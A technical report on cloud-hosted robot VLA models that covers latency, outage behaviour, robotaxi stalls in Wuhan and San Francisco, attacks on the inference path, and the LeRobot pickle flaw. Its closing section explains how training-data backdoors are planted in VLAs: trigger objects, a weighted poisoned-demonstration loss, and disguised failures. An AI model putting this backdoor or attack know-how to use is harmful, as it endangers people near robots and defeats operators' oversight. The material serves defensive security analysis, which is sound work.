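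RoboECC, which splits a vision-language-action (VLA) model between the robot and the cloud, was up to 3.3 times faster than running the model on the robot alone, but running it entirely in the cloud was faster still. OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, took 1,119 ms on an older Jetson computer, 354 ms with the split and 151 ms entirely on the server. The split moved only 2 of the model's 14 gigabytes off the server. A robot that needs both machines for every answer depends on the provider as much as a fully hosted one does, and here it was also slower.

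In *ActECC*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) time cloud requests by estimating how long a chunk remains usable. They found that old chunks tend to go wrong when the robot's speed changes sharply. Their system adds up the predicted motion and treats the chunk as expired once the total passes a set limit. It requests a new chunk as late as the expected delay allows. Compared with a split system that uses fixed chunk lengths, it cut cloud calls by up to 45% and the delay per action by up to 27%. Fewer calls allow more robots to share a server, but a late request leaves less time to recover from a network problem. ActECC also sets its safety margin from past delays, which may not include unusually long ones.

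These delay figures are safer to compare within a paper than between papers. GR00T N1.5 took 197 ms per action on a Jetson in the ActECC tests, while the same type of Jetson took 53 ms per request in the Robion tests, but the two papers define delay differently.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, train a model to work with answers that arrive late. Their system, CloudEdgeVLA, runs a 7-billion-parameter backbone remotely and a small image encoder and action network next to the robot. The remote part describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. The local part combines this description with the current image and never waits for an update.

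Each training example pairs the current camera image with one from up to 20 steps earlier in the same recording, chosen at random. The backbone processes both images. The local network combines each result with the current image, and in both cases it is trained to produce the correct action for the current moment. Details such as the gripper's exact position are of little use to the backbone because they are often out of date. It does better by extracting information that stays true for longer, such as which object the robot should pick up and where to put it. The local network learns to take positions from the current image.

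In simulation, with random delays of up to 40 steps, CloudEdgeVLA completed 64–78% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks. VLASH, an earlier method that estimates where the robot will be when the answer arrives, completed at most 6%. With no delay, CloudEdgeVLA completed 92–98%, at most about two percentage points less than the model it was built on. Without the local image, its success rate on one group of tasks with shorter delays dropped from 94% to 81%.

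Peng and colleagues also tested their split design on a physical arm that had to put a toy bear in a box. With one second of added delay, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts, and in seven of ten when the target moved while the arm was reaching. VLASH failed every time. The test was small and covered a single task, and the "local" computer was a workstation with a powerful gaming GPU, which many mobile robots couldn't carry. Still, this is the clearest evidence that a split design can tolerate delays that would severely impair an ordinary VLA. It doesn't tolerate disconnection, though, since even a description of the task eventually goes out of date. Peng and colleagues recommend adding a local fallback program for long disconnections.

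### Gemini Robotics 2 and the gap between hosted and on-device models

In July 2026 Google DeepMind replaced its 2025 models with three new ones (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Gemini Robotics 2 is the company's most capable VLA and can control a humanoid's whole body, including its fingers. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a planning model. On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA for robots that must work without a connection.

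The announcement gives no delay for Gemini Robotics 2 and doesn't specify whether it runs in the cloud, on the robot or both. The figures of 160 and 250 ms are for the 2025 model, and nothing in the announcement shows that they apply to its successor. The "0.96s" that Hansen and Xu report for ER 2 is its average error in identifying when something happens in a video, such as a cup becoming full, not its response time. They claim that ER 2 answers in under a second but give no measurement.

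ER 2 is a hosted model. According to its model card from Google DeepMind (2026), it builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and outputs text, not motor commands. Google's developer page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, lists an ordinary version that handles separate requests and a streaming version that takes in live video. The public streaming version accepts one video frame a second, so it may not register a dropped object until up to a second later. That is fast enough to decide on the next step but far too slow to catch the object, so the VLA has to do the catching.

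A developer can pair ER 2 with any VLA, including On-Device 2. With On-Device 2, only planning uses the network, as the robot sends video and receives the name of the next step. During an outage, the robot would lose its planner but could in principle finish its current step. If the VLA is also hosted remotely, the robot needs two remote models, one to choose the step and one to control the movement.

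If a local VLA performs much worse than a hosted one, customers will choose the hosted one whatever its risks. Most published comparisons are from 2025. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) compared the first on-device version with the flagship in tests of how well they handled new scenes, instructions and movements. The flagship succeeded in roughly 60–75% of attempts, the on-device version in 52–74%, and the best earlier on-device model in 11–36%.

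The gap was wider when Google trained both models on new tasks with fewer than 100 examples. The flagship succeeded 80% of the time and the on-device version about 68%. If each failure brings in a remote worker, the on-device fleet needs about 60% more help, because it fails about 32 times in 100 attempts instead of 20. These results are consistent with Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, which describes the smaller model's results as competitive on tasks that resemble its training.

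For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind repeats that description but compares the model only with its predecessor. On one new two-armed robot, On-Device 2 succeeded in 76% of attempts after a few hours of training data per task, against 33% for the older version. On a cheaper robot, the figures were 53% and 7%. The card also lists two weaknesses, unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints. The announcement presents Gemini Robotics 2 as strongest in those areas, so the gap between the two models may well be larger for a humanoid than for a pair of arms at a table, though neither document measures it.

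*CLIFT* (2026) nevertheless adapts Gemini Robotics On-Device to humanoid tasks through further training. The VLA sets targets for the arms and hands and a walking speed and direction for the legs. A separate controller on the robot converts these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The robot finishes each 1.6-second chunk of actions before it plans again. If someone moves the object just after a chunk begins, the VLA can't respond for about a second and a half, several times longer than in Physical Intelligence's test with 200 ms of added network delay. Running the model on the robot protects it from a bad connection, but the robot's reaction time depends more on how often it replans.

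Differences in access also push developers towards cloud-hosted models. Google offers ER 2, which runs on its servers, to any developer through its API. Google DeepMind still limits On-Device 2, which doesn't depend on those servers, to selected testers, so a small company has to apply to use it.

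## What robots do when the service stops answering

With Physical Intelligence's settings for π0, a fully hosted robot has less than a second of movement left when its server stops responding. What happens next depends mostly on the robot's own software and on whether that kind of machine can safely stand still.

### The last second of movement

A π0 chunk covers one second from the moment the robot takes the picture, and with the 139 ms delay on Physical Intelligence's mobile robot, the first seven of the chunk's 50 actions are out of date on arrival. The movement left is

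seconds left = (H − k) / f

where H is the number of actions in the chunk, k is the number already performed or out of date, and f is the number of actions per second. Here that gives (50 − 7) / 50 = 0.86 seconds. The robot has this much only if the server fails just after a new chunk arrives. In the timeline below, the robot requests its next chunk halfway through the current one, and the server fails before it can answer.

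| Time since the picture | Event | Movement left |
|---|---|---|
| 139 ms | The chunk arrives | 0.86 s |
| 500 ms | The robot sends its next picture to a server that has failed | 0.50 s |
| 639 ms | The next chunk is due and doesn't come | 0.36 s |
| 1,000 ms | The queue is empty | None |

The robot has no sign of trouble until 639 ms, when about 360 ms of its plan remain. If the usual delay is 339 ms, as in the company's slowest test, only about 160 ms remain. An arm moving at half a metre a second covers 18 centimetres in 360 ms, and by the end it is following a plan based on a picture that is a second old.

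Longer action chunks, like the 1.6-second ones in *CLIFT*, give a robot more time before it runs out of actions, but they also make it slower to react. That matters little when the robot is folding laundry but a good deal when it is working next to people.

### From an empty queue to a safe stop

Once the queue is empty, the motors' behavior depends on the kind of command they last received. If the commands are joint positions, the motor controller holds the last one and the arm freezes. If they are velocities, a controller that repeats the last command keeps the arm moving in the same direction until something blocks it. Repeating a torque command can make the arm speed up or sag. X Square's controller pauses the robot instead, but each developer has to build in that pause.

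The usual protection is a timer called a watchdog, which restarts with every valid command. If it runs out, the robot begins its safe stop, the state its designers chose for when it can't continue normally.

A robot with an action queue needs a second timer that tracks the age of the image behind the current chunk. Its computer can keep sending queued commands for most of a second after the server fails, so the motor controller receives a normal stream of commands until the queue runs out. Tracking the time since the last message is less reliable, because a server that has partly hung may keep returning answers computed from an old image.

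The timer must be long enough to avoid needless stops but short enough to expire before the robot runs out of queued actions. At the rate of late answers that Robion's target allows, a fleet of 1,000 robots sending two requests a second each would receive about 40 late answers every second, and it would get little done if each one triggered a safe stop. In the timeline above, a limit of 800 ms after the picture is taken would allow 161 ms of delay beyond the usual and still leave ten actions, or 0.2 seconds, for slowing down.

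When the service stops answering, a robot arm with an empty gripper can hold still for as long as necessary. An arm holding a full tray has to keep its motors powered or lock its brakes, because otherwise it may drop the tray.

The next step is to ask a person for help. This works if the model has failed but the network hasn't. If the network is down, the request can't be sent, and somebody has to go to the robot. A warehouse has staff who can do that, but a delivery robot on a pavement may wait a long time.

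When the service returns, the robot should take a new picture and discard any remaining actions from the old chunk, since someone may have moved the object or reached into the workspace. If the whole fleet does this at once, servers sized for staggered requests can fall behind again, so it helps if each robot waits a random interval before reconnecting.

### Machines that can't simply stop

A humanoid keeps its balance by constantly shifting its weight and moving its feet. If its motors lock in the middle of a step, it tips over much as a broom does when balanced on its end. For a small lean, and treating the robot's mass as a single point at height h,

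lean after t seconds ≈ starting lean × cosh(t / √(h/g))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With h = 0.9 metres, √(h/g) is 0.30 seconds. A lean of one degree grows to almost three degrees in half a second and to about 14 degrees in a full second, by which time the robot will probably fall unless it takes a step. Cutting the power, a normal emergency measure for a factory arm, makes a walking robot collapse on whatever is beside it.

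A humanoid's safe stop has to be a controlled movement, such as finishing the step and then standing or sitting down. The robot can do this without the server only if its balance controller runs on board, as it does in *CLIFT* and in Figure's Helix 02. The controller also needs a rule for what to do when instructions stop arriving. If a VLA like the one in *CLIFT* set a forward speed and then stopped sending commands, a controller without a timer would keep the robot upright and walking at that speed, even into a wall.

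A self-driving car that stops when the service fails can end up in a dangerous place. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres an hour needs roughly 70 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and hard braking on a dry road. The driver may be closer than that before seeing a stationary car in the fast lane, especially if a lorry blocks the view. Pulling over is safer than braking in the lane, but it means changing lanes through traffic, so the car's own cameras and driving software must still be working.

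### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, runs its largest operation in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars there stopped where they were. Police began receiving calls around 8:57 p.m., as Zhang reported in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars halted in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, mentions some collisions, but police reported no injuries.

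One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. In an interview for Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), he said a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took almost two hours that night. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because cars were passing close by. His car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

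Another passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button, learned that there was a network fault, and got out, according to a Chinese press account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Others told reporters that the button didn't work. This is roughly what one would expect if 100 cars needed help at once from a team used to a few at a time, although a fault in the call system would look the same to a passenger.

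The police's preliminary finding was "system failure." On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not explained the fault or how it had fixed it.

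Several commentators have nonetheless described the stall as a cloud failure. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, but names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the company's systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. This was an outside expert's guess. The passengers' accounts also suggest a lost connection, but a recorded message is weak evidence, and "network fault" could mean the mobile network, a server at Baidu or a software update that broke the connection on each car. A lost connection is probably the best guess, though unconfirmed. The cars also share maps, and a fault in those maps led to a suspension of Apollo Go in Wuhan in August 2024.

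It's also unclear what share of the fleet stopped. Tech Brew puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars. If that is right, about a tenth of them stalled, but nobody has published how many were on the road that evening. If every active car stopped, that would suggest a fault in one shared component, whereas if only some did, the cause would more likely be narrower, such as one group of servers, one software version or one part of the city.

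Baidu's outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles in April. Robotaxi companies couldn't add cars, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Shares in Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide fell, although both companies said their services were operating normally. Baidu's own service in Wuhan stopped completely.

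Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and gradually began issuing permits again, but only in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Residents of Wuhan saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers, and by August passengers could book rides in a few outlying districts. In one of them, Caidian, the app accepted orders but customers waited a long time without getting a car. According to ifeng, a draft national standard completed in June would require cars to use their own software to handle a lost connection. On 18 August, Apollo Go changed its terms of service so that passengers accept network failures, power cuts and hacking as known risks when they order a ride.

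### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months before the Wuhan stall, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. Their onboard driving software kept working, but the staff who handle the cars' requests for help couldn't keep up.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker, who doesn't steer, to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends advice, and the car then normally proceeds on its own. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars waited in the road.

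Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was small. Making one car wait for confirmation has almost no downside and may prevent a crash. Each car was behaving as its designers intended, but when several hundred cars follow the same rule in the same blackout, they all need confirmation within the same few hours.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services. The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer.

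SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, described that last figure as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were there, so many must have stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. If every stop had happened at a dark signal, between a fifth and a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a long wait, but the true share is lower.

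In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews had to fetch most of the rest. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

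The transport agency's filing also describes how the problem affected the city's emergency services. Between 2 p.m. and midnight the city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another before more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted the company himself. The hotline was separate from remote assistance, and the same blackout overloaded both.

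Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service stops new bookings but leaves the cars on the street. At a city hearing on 2 March, Sam Cooper of Waymo said the company had let trips in progress continue so that passengers could reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Stranded cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, remote workers may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

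The mobile network may also have contributed to the delays. Tech Brew reports that it was down, which would have cut some cars off from the remote staff entirely. In its accounts, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention the network.

Since then, Waymo has added an alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. Both measures are sensible and probably faster than hiring. But the region marker only helps cars that receive it, and it covers a kind of emergency Waymo has already seen. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

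### How a help desk runs out of people

A simple model shows why remote assistance can work well for months and then collapse within minutes. On average, the number of staff who are busy at any moment is

staff needed = cars × minutes per call / minutes between requests from each car

If 1,000 cars each ask for help every 30 minutes and a call takes two minutes, the calls keep about 67 people busy on average (1,000 × 2 / 30). Requests arrive unevenly, so a manager might have 80 people on duty, and cars would then rarely wait.

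In a blackout, each car might request help every five minutes. The company would then need 400 people (1,000 × 2 / 5) but has only 80. They can finish 40 calls a minute, so answering every car once takes 25 minutes. Each car spends 20 of those minutes waiting, so about 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

| Staff on duty | Each car needs help every | Average wait | Cars waiting |
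|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |
| 80 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 800 |
| 160 | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 600 |
| 80 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |

All 1,000 cars ask their first question within five minutes of the change, and the staff can answer about 200 of them in that time. Doubling the staff would still leave about 600 cars waiting, and so would halving the number of questions. The company has to do both, or much more of one.

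The numbers are invented, but Waymo's are not wildly different. At the March hearing, its representatives said that about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, serve a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. According to SFCTA, they declined to give a ratio of remote staff to cars, so the 70 may not be the number on duty at any one time. If all 70 were working and a call took two minutes, they could answer 35 cars a minute, enough for each car in the fleet to get help about once every 86 minutes. If they had ignored every other city, they could have reached each of the 829 cars in the blackout area about once every 24 minutes. Waymo hasn't published how long its calls take, and many may be shorter. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the hearing that it can add assistants when demand grows, but it didn't add them quickly enough that evening.

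The calculation also applies to warehouse arms or cleaning robots whose operators rely on remote staff, but an outage of their hosted model makes each call longer as well. A person who only gives advice can't replace a missing VLA, so someone would have to steer each robot by hand, and a thousand robots would need close to a thousand people.

### When the provider closes

Some home robots have already lost their servers permanently. Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children from the American company Embodied, used language models in the cloud to hold conversations. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, and warned parents that the robot would stop working. In March 2019 Jibo, a tabletop robot for families, played its owners a farewell message saying that its servers would be shut down.

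A temporary failure did less harm to Roomba vacuum cleaners. On 25 November 2020 an outage at Amazon's cloud business disabled their phone app for hours, but the cleaning program runs on the vacuum itself, so owners could still start it with the button on top.

A motionless Moxie is not dangerous, and its owners had some warning. Embodied published software that let owners run a substitute server at home, but they had to install a final update from the company before the old servers shut down so that the robot would accept the new one. If a factory relied on a hosted VLA and the provider closed, it would still have its arms, cameras and motor controllers, but no model to generate the arms' movements. Replacing the model would take more than changing the server's address, because the new model would need training on that robot and that task.

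## What a compromised inference server can do

Someone who breaks into the serving path, the network, gateway and GPU servers between a robot and its hosted model, can deliberately cut robots off from the model's answers, as an outage would. They can also read what the robots send, change what comes back and, depending on the software in use, run their own programs on the robots.

### Four powers

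A compromised server that only reads the traffic is the hardest to notice, because the robots behave exactly as before. A robot with three cameras that makes two requests a second sends 21,600 pictures an hour, along with its joint readings and written instruction. In a factory the pictures may show an unreleased product, and in a home they show the rooms and the people in them.

If the attacker withholds answers, the robots go into the same safe stop as in an ordinary outage, but at a time the attacker picks, perhaps when most arms are carrying something. The attacker can also slow the answers down. With real-time chunking, an extra 200 ms may cause no drop in output, but each robot would react a fifth of a second later to a hand in its way.

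An attacker who alters the server's answers controls the robot's movement. Some robots blend each new chunk with the old one, but this softens the change only briefly. In the earlier timeline of a failing server, the last genuine chunk would run out 361 ms after the first false one arrived. The false movements could be violent, or slight enough to look like wear, such as a gripper that opens a little early and drops one part in ten.

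The most serious thing an intruder can do is run code on the robots' own computers, because that code may still be on every robot after the operator has cleaned the server. The code can also switch off checks that run on the same computer, like those in *ChunkVLA-AM*, and reach other machines on the customer's network. An intruder can run code on a robot only if the robot's software treats something from the server as a program, either by mistake or because the provider also sends software updates.

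| Design | What an intruder can see | What stops if they withhold answers | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hosted VLA | Images from every connected robot | All movement, within about a second | Every movement |
| Site server | The same, for one site | The same, for one site | The same, for one site |
| Split architecture | Images, or partial results that may still reveal the scene | Guidance to the small model, which soon goes out of date | The guidance, which the small model turns into movement |
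| On-device VLA with a hosted planning model | Video sent to the planning model | New steps; the current one can finish | The written steps and tool calls |
| Everything on the robot | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first four designs, the fourth power depends on the robot's software. Compromising one GPU server exposes only the robots it serves, while compromising the gateway exposes the whole fleet.

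The last row covers only the serving path. Robots with no hosted model have their own vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw in the operating system of Universal Robots' factory arms, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. If the owner had enabled a certain control port, anyone who could reach it could run commands on the arm's controller. But the attacker had to get onto each factory's network separately, whereas one break-in at a hosted service reaches robots at many sites.

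### The LeRobot flaw

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source software for training and running robot models. It includes the system described earlier, in which a policy server runs the model and a client program queues the returned actions for the robot. Both programs had the same serious flaw, CVE-2026-25874.

The server accepted connections from anyone who could reach it over the network, and the messages were unencrypted. Both programs also unpacked messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickled message contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include commands for the receiving computer to run. An action chunk is a grid of numbers, so sending one doesn't require pickle.

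An attacker who reached the server could therefore take it over and send harmful answers to every robot that asked it for actions. Someone on the network between the server and a robot could attack the robot without touching the server, because the robot had no way to check where an answer came from. The flaw thus gave an intruder all four powers. The Hacker News reported that Resecurity, a security company, also warned that an attacker could steal passwords and model files, since programs like this often run with broad access to a company's network.

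Hugging Face's setup guide, *Asynchronous Inference*, describes a server that starts without a model and loads whichever one the client specifies. The guide's example commands include no password or certificate, but they start the server at an address that only programs on the same machine can reach, so a user who copies them unchanged doesn't expose it to the network. A user whose GPU is in another machine has to make the server reachable over the network.

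MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record, lists all versions up to 0.5.1 as affected and rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Tenable's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) rates it 9.8 on an older version of the same scale. The 9.3 rating assumes no effect on systems beyond the one attacked and leaves the physical safety field undefined, so it does not account for the danger to people near a robot.

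A researcher using the name "chenpinji" reported the flaw in December 2025. In January, Steven Palma, technical lead of Hugging Face's LeRobot project, acknowledged the risk and said that LeRobot had so far been mainly "a research and prototyping tool". Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck later found the flaw independently and confirmed it on version 0.4.3. MITRE's record, published on 23 April, gives 27 February 2026 as the date the flaw became public. Lobstein pointed out that Hugging Face had created Safetensors, a format for model data, because pickle is dangerous, and that comments in LeRobot's code suppressed a security scanner's warnings about the risky lines.

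Palma's description was probably fair for most users, but not all. Trossen Robotics, which sells robot arms, recommends this server and client for slow VLAs such as π0 in its *Async Inference* documentation. LeRobot had a similar gap earlier. According to GCVE's *GHSA-472G-659M-76XF* (2025), a component for controlling a robot remotely lacked authentication in versions up to 0.3.3, although an attacker had to be on the local network.

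The maintainers planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July 2026. The release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), doesn't mention the flaw, pickle or the policy server. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, still named no fixed version when it changed on 16 July. Its upper limit of 0.5.1 for affected versions comes from a record that predates 0.6.0, so it is no evidence that the newer version is safe. Whether 0.6.0 contains the fix remains unconfirmed, and a user would have to check the code.

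No real attack using this flaw is publicly known. On 24 April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded only a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works. Radical Notion's *Hugging Face LeRobot Vulnerabilities* also finds no LeRobot flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. This is only mildly reassuring, because a small laboratory with an exposed server might not notice a break-in, or might not report it.

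### Why false answers are harder to handle than missing ones

A timer can detect a missing answer but not a false one that arrives on time, and a backup server doesn't help if nobody has a reason to switch to it. Checking an answer by recomputing it elsewhere is also difficult, because a model like π0 starts from random noise and will usually give different answers to the same picture even when neither server is compromised.

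*IndoorR2X* (Yang, Teotia and colleagues, 2026) compared missing and false information in simulated homes where three robots did household jobs together. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 planned for the whole team, using a shared record of the house that combined the robots' observations with reports from household devices and fixed security cameras. The cameras covered about half the floor area.

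When Yang and colleagues removed every object detection from the cameras, the robot team still succeeded in 92% of attempts, the same rate as with working cameras, but travelled further to find things. When the researchers instead falsified device states, for example by reporting a device as off when it was on, success fell steadily as they added more false reports. Their explanation is that missing information mainly delays the planning model, while false information can make it skip a necessary step, such as switching off a television that is already recorded as off.

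Late information had a milder effect. With a delay of ten simulation steps, success fell to 87% and the robots travelled about 15% further, partly because they acted on outdated reports.

The result has limited generality. Robots that shared observations but never had the cameras also scored 92%, so the cameras reduced walking but weren't needed to complete the tasks. Missing information did little harm because the robots could look for themselves. A robot with a fully hosted VLA has no such substitute and has to stop when the server stops responding. The test also falsified the information given to a planning model rather than the movements produced by a VLA. It simulated faulty reports in general, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones, so the steady decline may understate the harm from a deliberate attack.

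### Protecting the serving path

With mutual authentication, the robot and the server each prove their identity before they exchange data, usually with a cryptographic key. This would have kept strangers out of LeRobot's server. It doesn't protect robots from an intruder who is already on the server and can use its key. A thief who extracts the key from a stolen robot can also connect as that robot, so each robot needs a separate key that the operator can revoke.

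Some operators rely on a private network instead, which protects them only as long as the network is private. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes another case, from October 2026, involving LMCache, which stores partial results so that language models can reuse them. Attackers could run code on an LMCache server without logging in if its owner had given it an address that other machines could reach, and no fix existed at the time.

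Standard encryption hides the images from anyone listening on the network and reveals tampering in transit. The protection ends where the server decrypts the message. In many cloud services that is the gateway, and the traffic behind it may be unencrypted. The GPU normally needs decrypted images to run the model, so encrypting the connection doesn't hide them from an intruder there.

Signed responses can protect chunks between the GPU server and the gateway. The GPU server attaches a cryptographic signature to each chunk, and the robot rejects any chunk altered after signing. This takes well under a millisecond on ordinary hardware, far less than running the model. The signature must also cover the request that the chunk answers, or an intruder could record a genuine chunk and resend it later, when it no longer fits the scene. If the gateway holds the signing key, signing adds little protection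 beyond encryption. If the GPU server holds it, an intruder on that server can sign false chunks. A valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't prove which model produced the answer.

Separating customers limits how far one break-in spreads. The safest arrangement gives each customer its own GPUs and keys, but it is expensive because dedicated GPUs sit idle much of the time. Running each customer's model as a separate program on a shared GPU costs less, but a flaw in the software that keeps the programs apart would expose every customer on that GPU.

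Separate hardware doesn't help if the service fails to check who owns which robot. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme found that Unitree's cloud service gave any account the Bluetooth key for another person's G1 humanoid, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). An attacker near the robot could use the key to help take it over. Unitree fixed the flaw in its cloud service in July 2026. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported a flaw that let strangers control other people's Shark vacuum cleaners. An attacker with an ordinary account may pass every identity and encryption check, so the service has to check ownership on each request.

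A narrow message format addresses the fourth power. For a robot with 14 controlled joints, a chunk of 50 actions is 700 numbers, and the robot's software can refuse anything else. OpenTau, another open-source system for running VLAs on a remote server, uses Protocol Buffers, in which developers define each message's fields in advance. The format alone isn't enough, because a raw-data field can still carry a pickled object, which is dangerous if the receiving program unpacks it. For model files, the security company Trail of Bits recommends avoiding pickle entirely in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), even though it makes the scanner. The scanner accepts only contents on a permitted list, so it also rejects some harmless files. Safer formats remove the embedded code but don't reveal whether someone has tampered with the weights.

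Movement commands can also be correctly formatted but harmful. Seven hundred numbers can pass a format check and still drive a gripper into a shelf unless the robot enforces its own limits.

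## How a poisoned model reaches every robot

Encryption and signed responses protect an action chunk on its way from the GPU to the robot, but they do not help if the checkpoint was already malicious when the operator loaded it. The server then sends the attacker's movements over a secure connection, so an attacker who altered the weights beforehand does not need to break into the serving path.

### From public data to the served checkpoint

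Several organisations usually contribute to a VLA before it moves a robot. OpenVLA combines the language model Llama 2 with image encoders, and its developers trained it on 970,000 recordings of real robots. A company that wants to use OpenVLA then fine-tunes it, training it further on recordings of the company's own robot and tasks. The company loads the resulting checkpoint on a server that its robots connect to. Someone could alter the model at any of these stages.

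| Stage | Who could alter the model | Who receives the change |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and images train the language and vision models | Anyone who can publish on the web | Every VLA built on those models |
| Robot recordings train the base VLA | Contractors and laboratories that supply recordings, the developer's staff | Every customer who starts from that base |
| The developer releases the weights | Anyone who takes over the developer's account or the download site | Everyone who downloads them afterwards |
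| A customer's recordings fine-tune the model | The people who make the recordings, the firm that runs the training | That customer's fleet |
| The provider stores and loads the checkpoint | Anyone who can write to the provider's storage | Every robot on that checkpoint |

Recordings that deployed robots send back for retraining are another way in, and some attacks on one maker's model also work on another's.

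A change to the base VLA can reach customers who share neither a server nor a checkpoint if it survives their fine-tuning. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustVLA* that most customers cannot audit the process that produced their model, so they couldn't look for such a change. When one company supplies the base model, the fine-tuning and the server, as Physical Intelligence does, the customer controls only its own recordings.

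Hugging Face, which distributes many robot models, suffered a break-in in July 2026 but found no evidence of tampering with its public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A published checksum, a short code computed from a file, lets users detect changes made to the file after its release. It doesn't help them detect poisoned training data, because the developer computes it from the already poisoned model.

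### How a backdoor works

A VLA learns from demonstrations, recordings in which a person guides the robot through a task. Each one pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements that followed. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds demonstrations that contain a trigger, such as a blue mug on the table, and in which the arm does something other than the assigned task. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, train on a sum of this kind:

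total error = error on clean demonstrations + λ × error on poisoned demonstrations

where λ sets how much the poisoned ones count. The model can make both errors small at once, because the mug separates the two kinds of scene. It ends up doing its job when the mug is absent and following the attacker's demonstrations when the mug is there.

Researchers have used many triggers besides mugs. In *FlowHijack* (2026) the trigger can be an upside-down cup or an open drawer, and in *State Backdoor* (2026) it is in the robot's own state. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines an object with a phrase to make the robot perform a long sequence of actions fixed in advance. In *TrapVLA* (2026), a phrase in the instruction makes the arm fail in a particular way, for example by grasping slightly to one side of the object, which would look like poor calibration.

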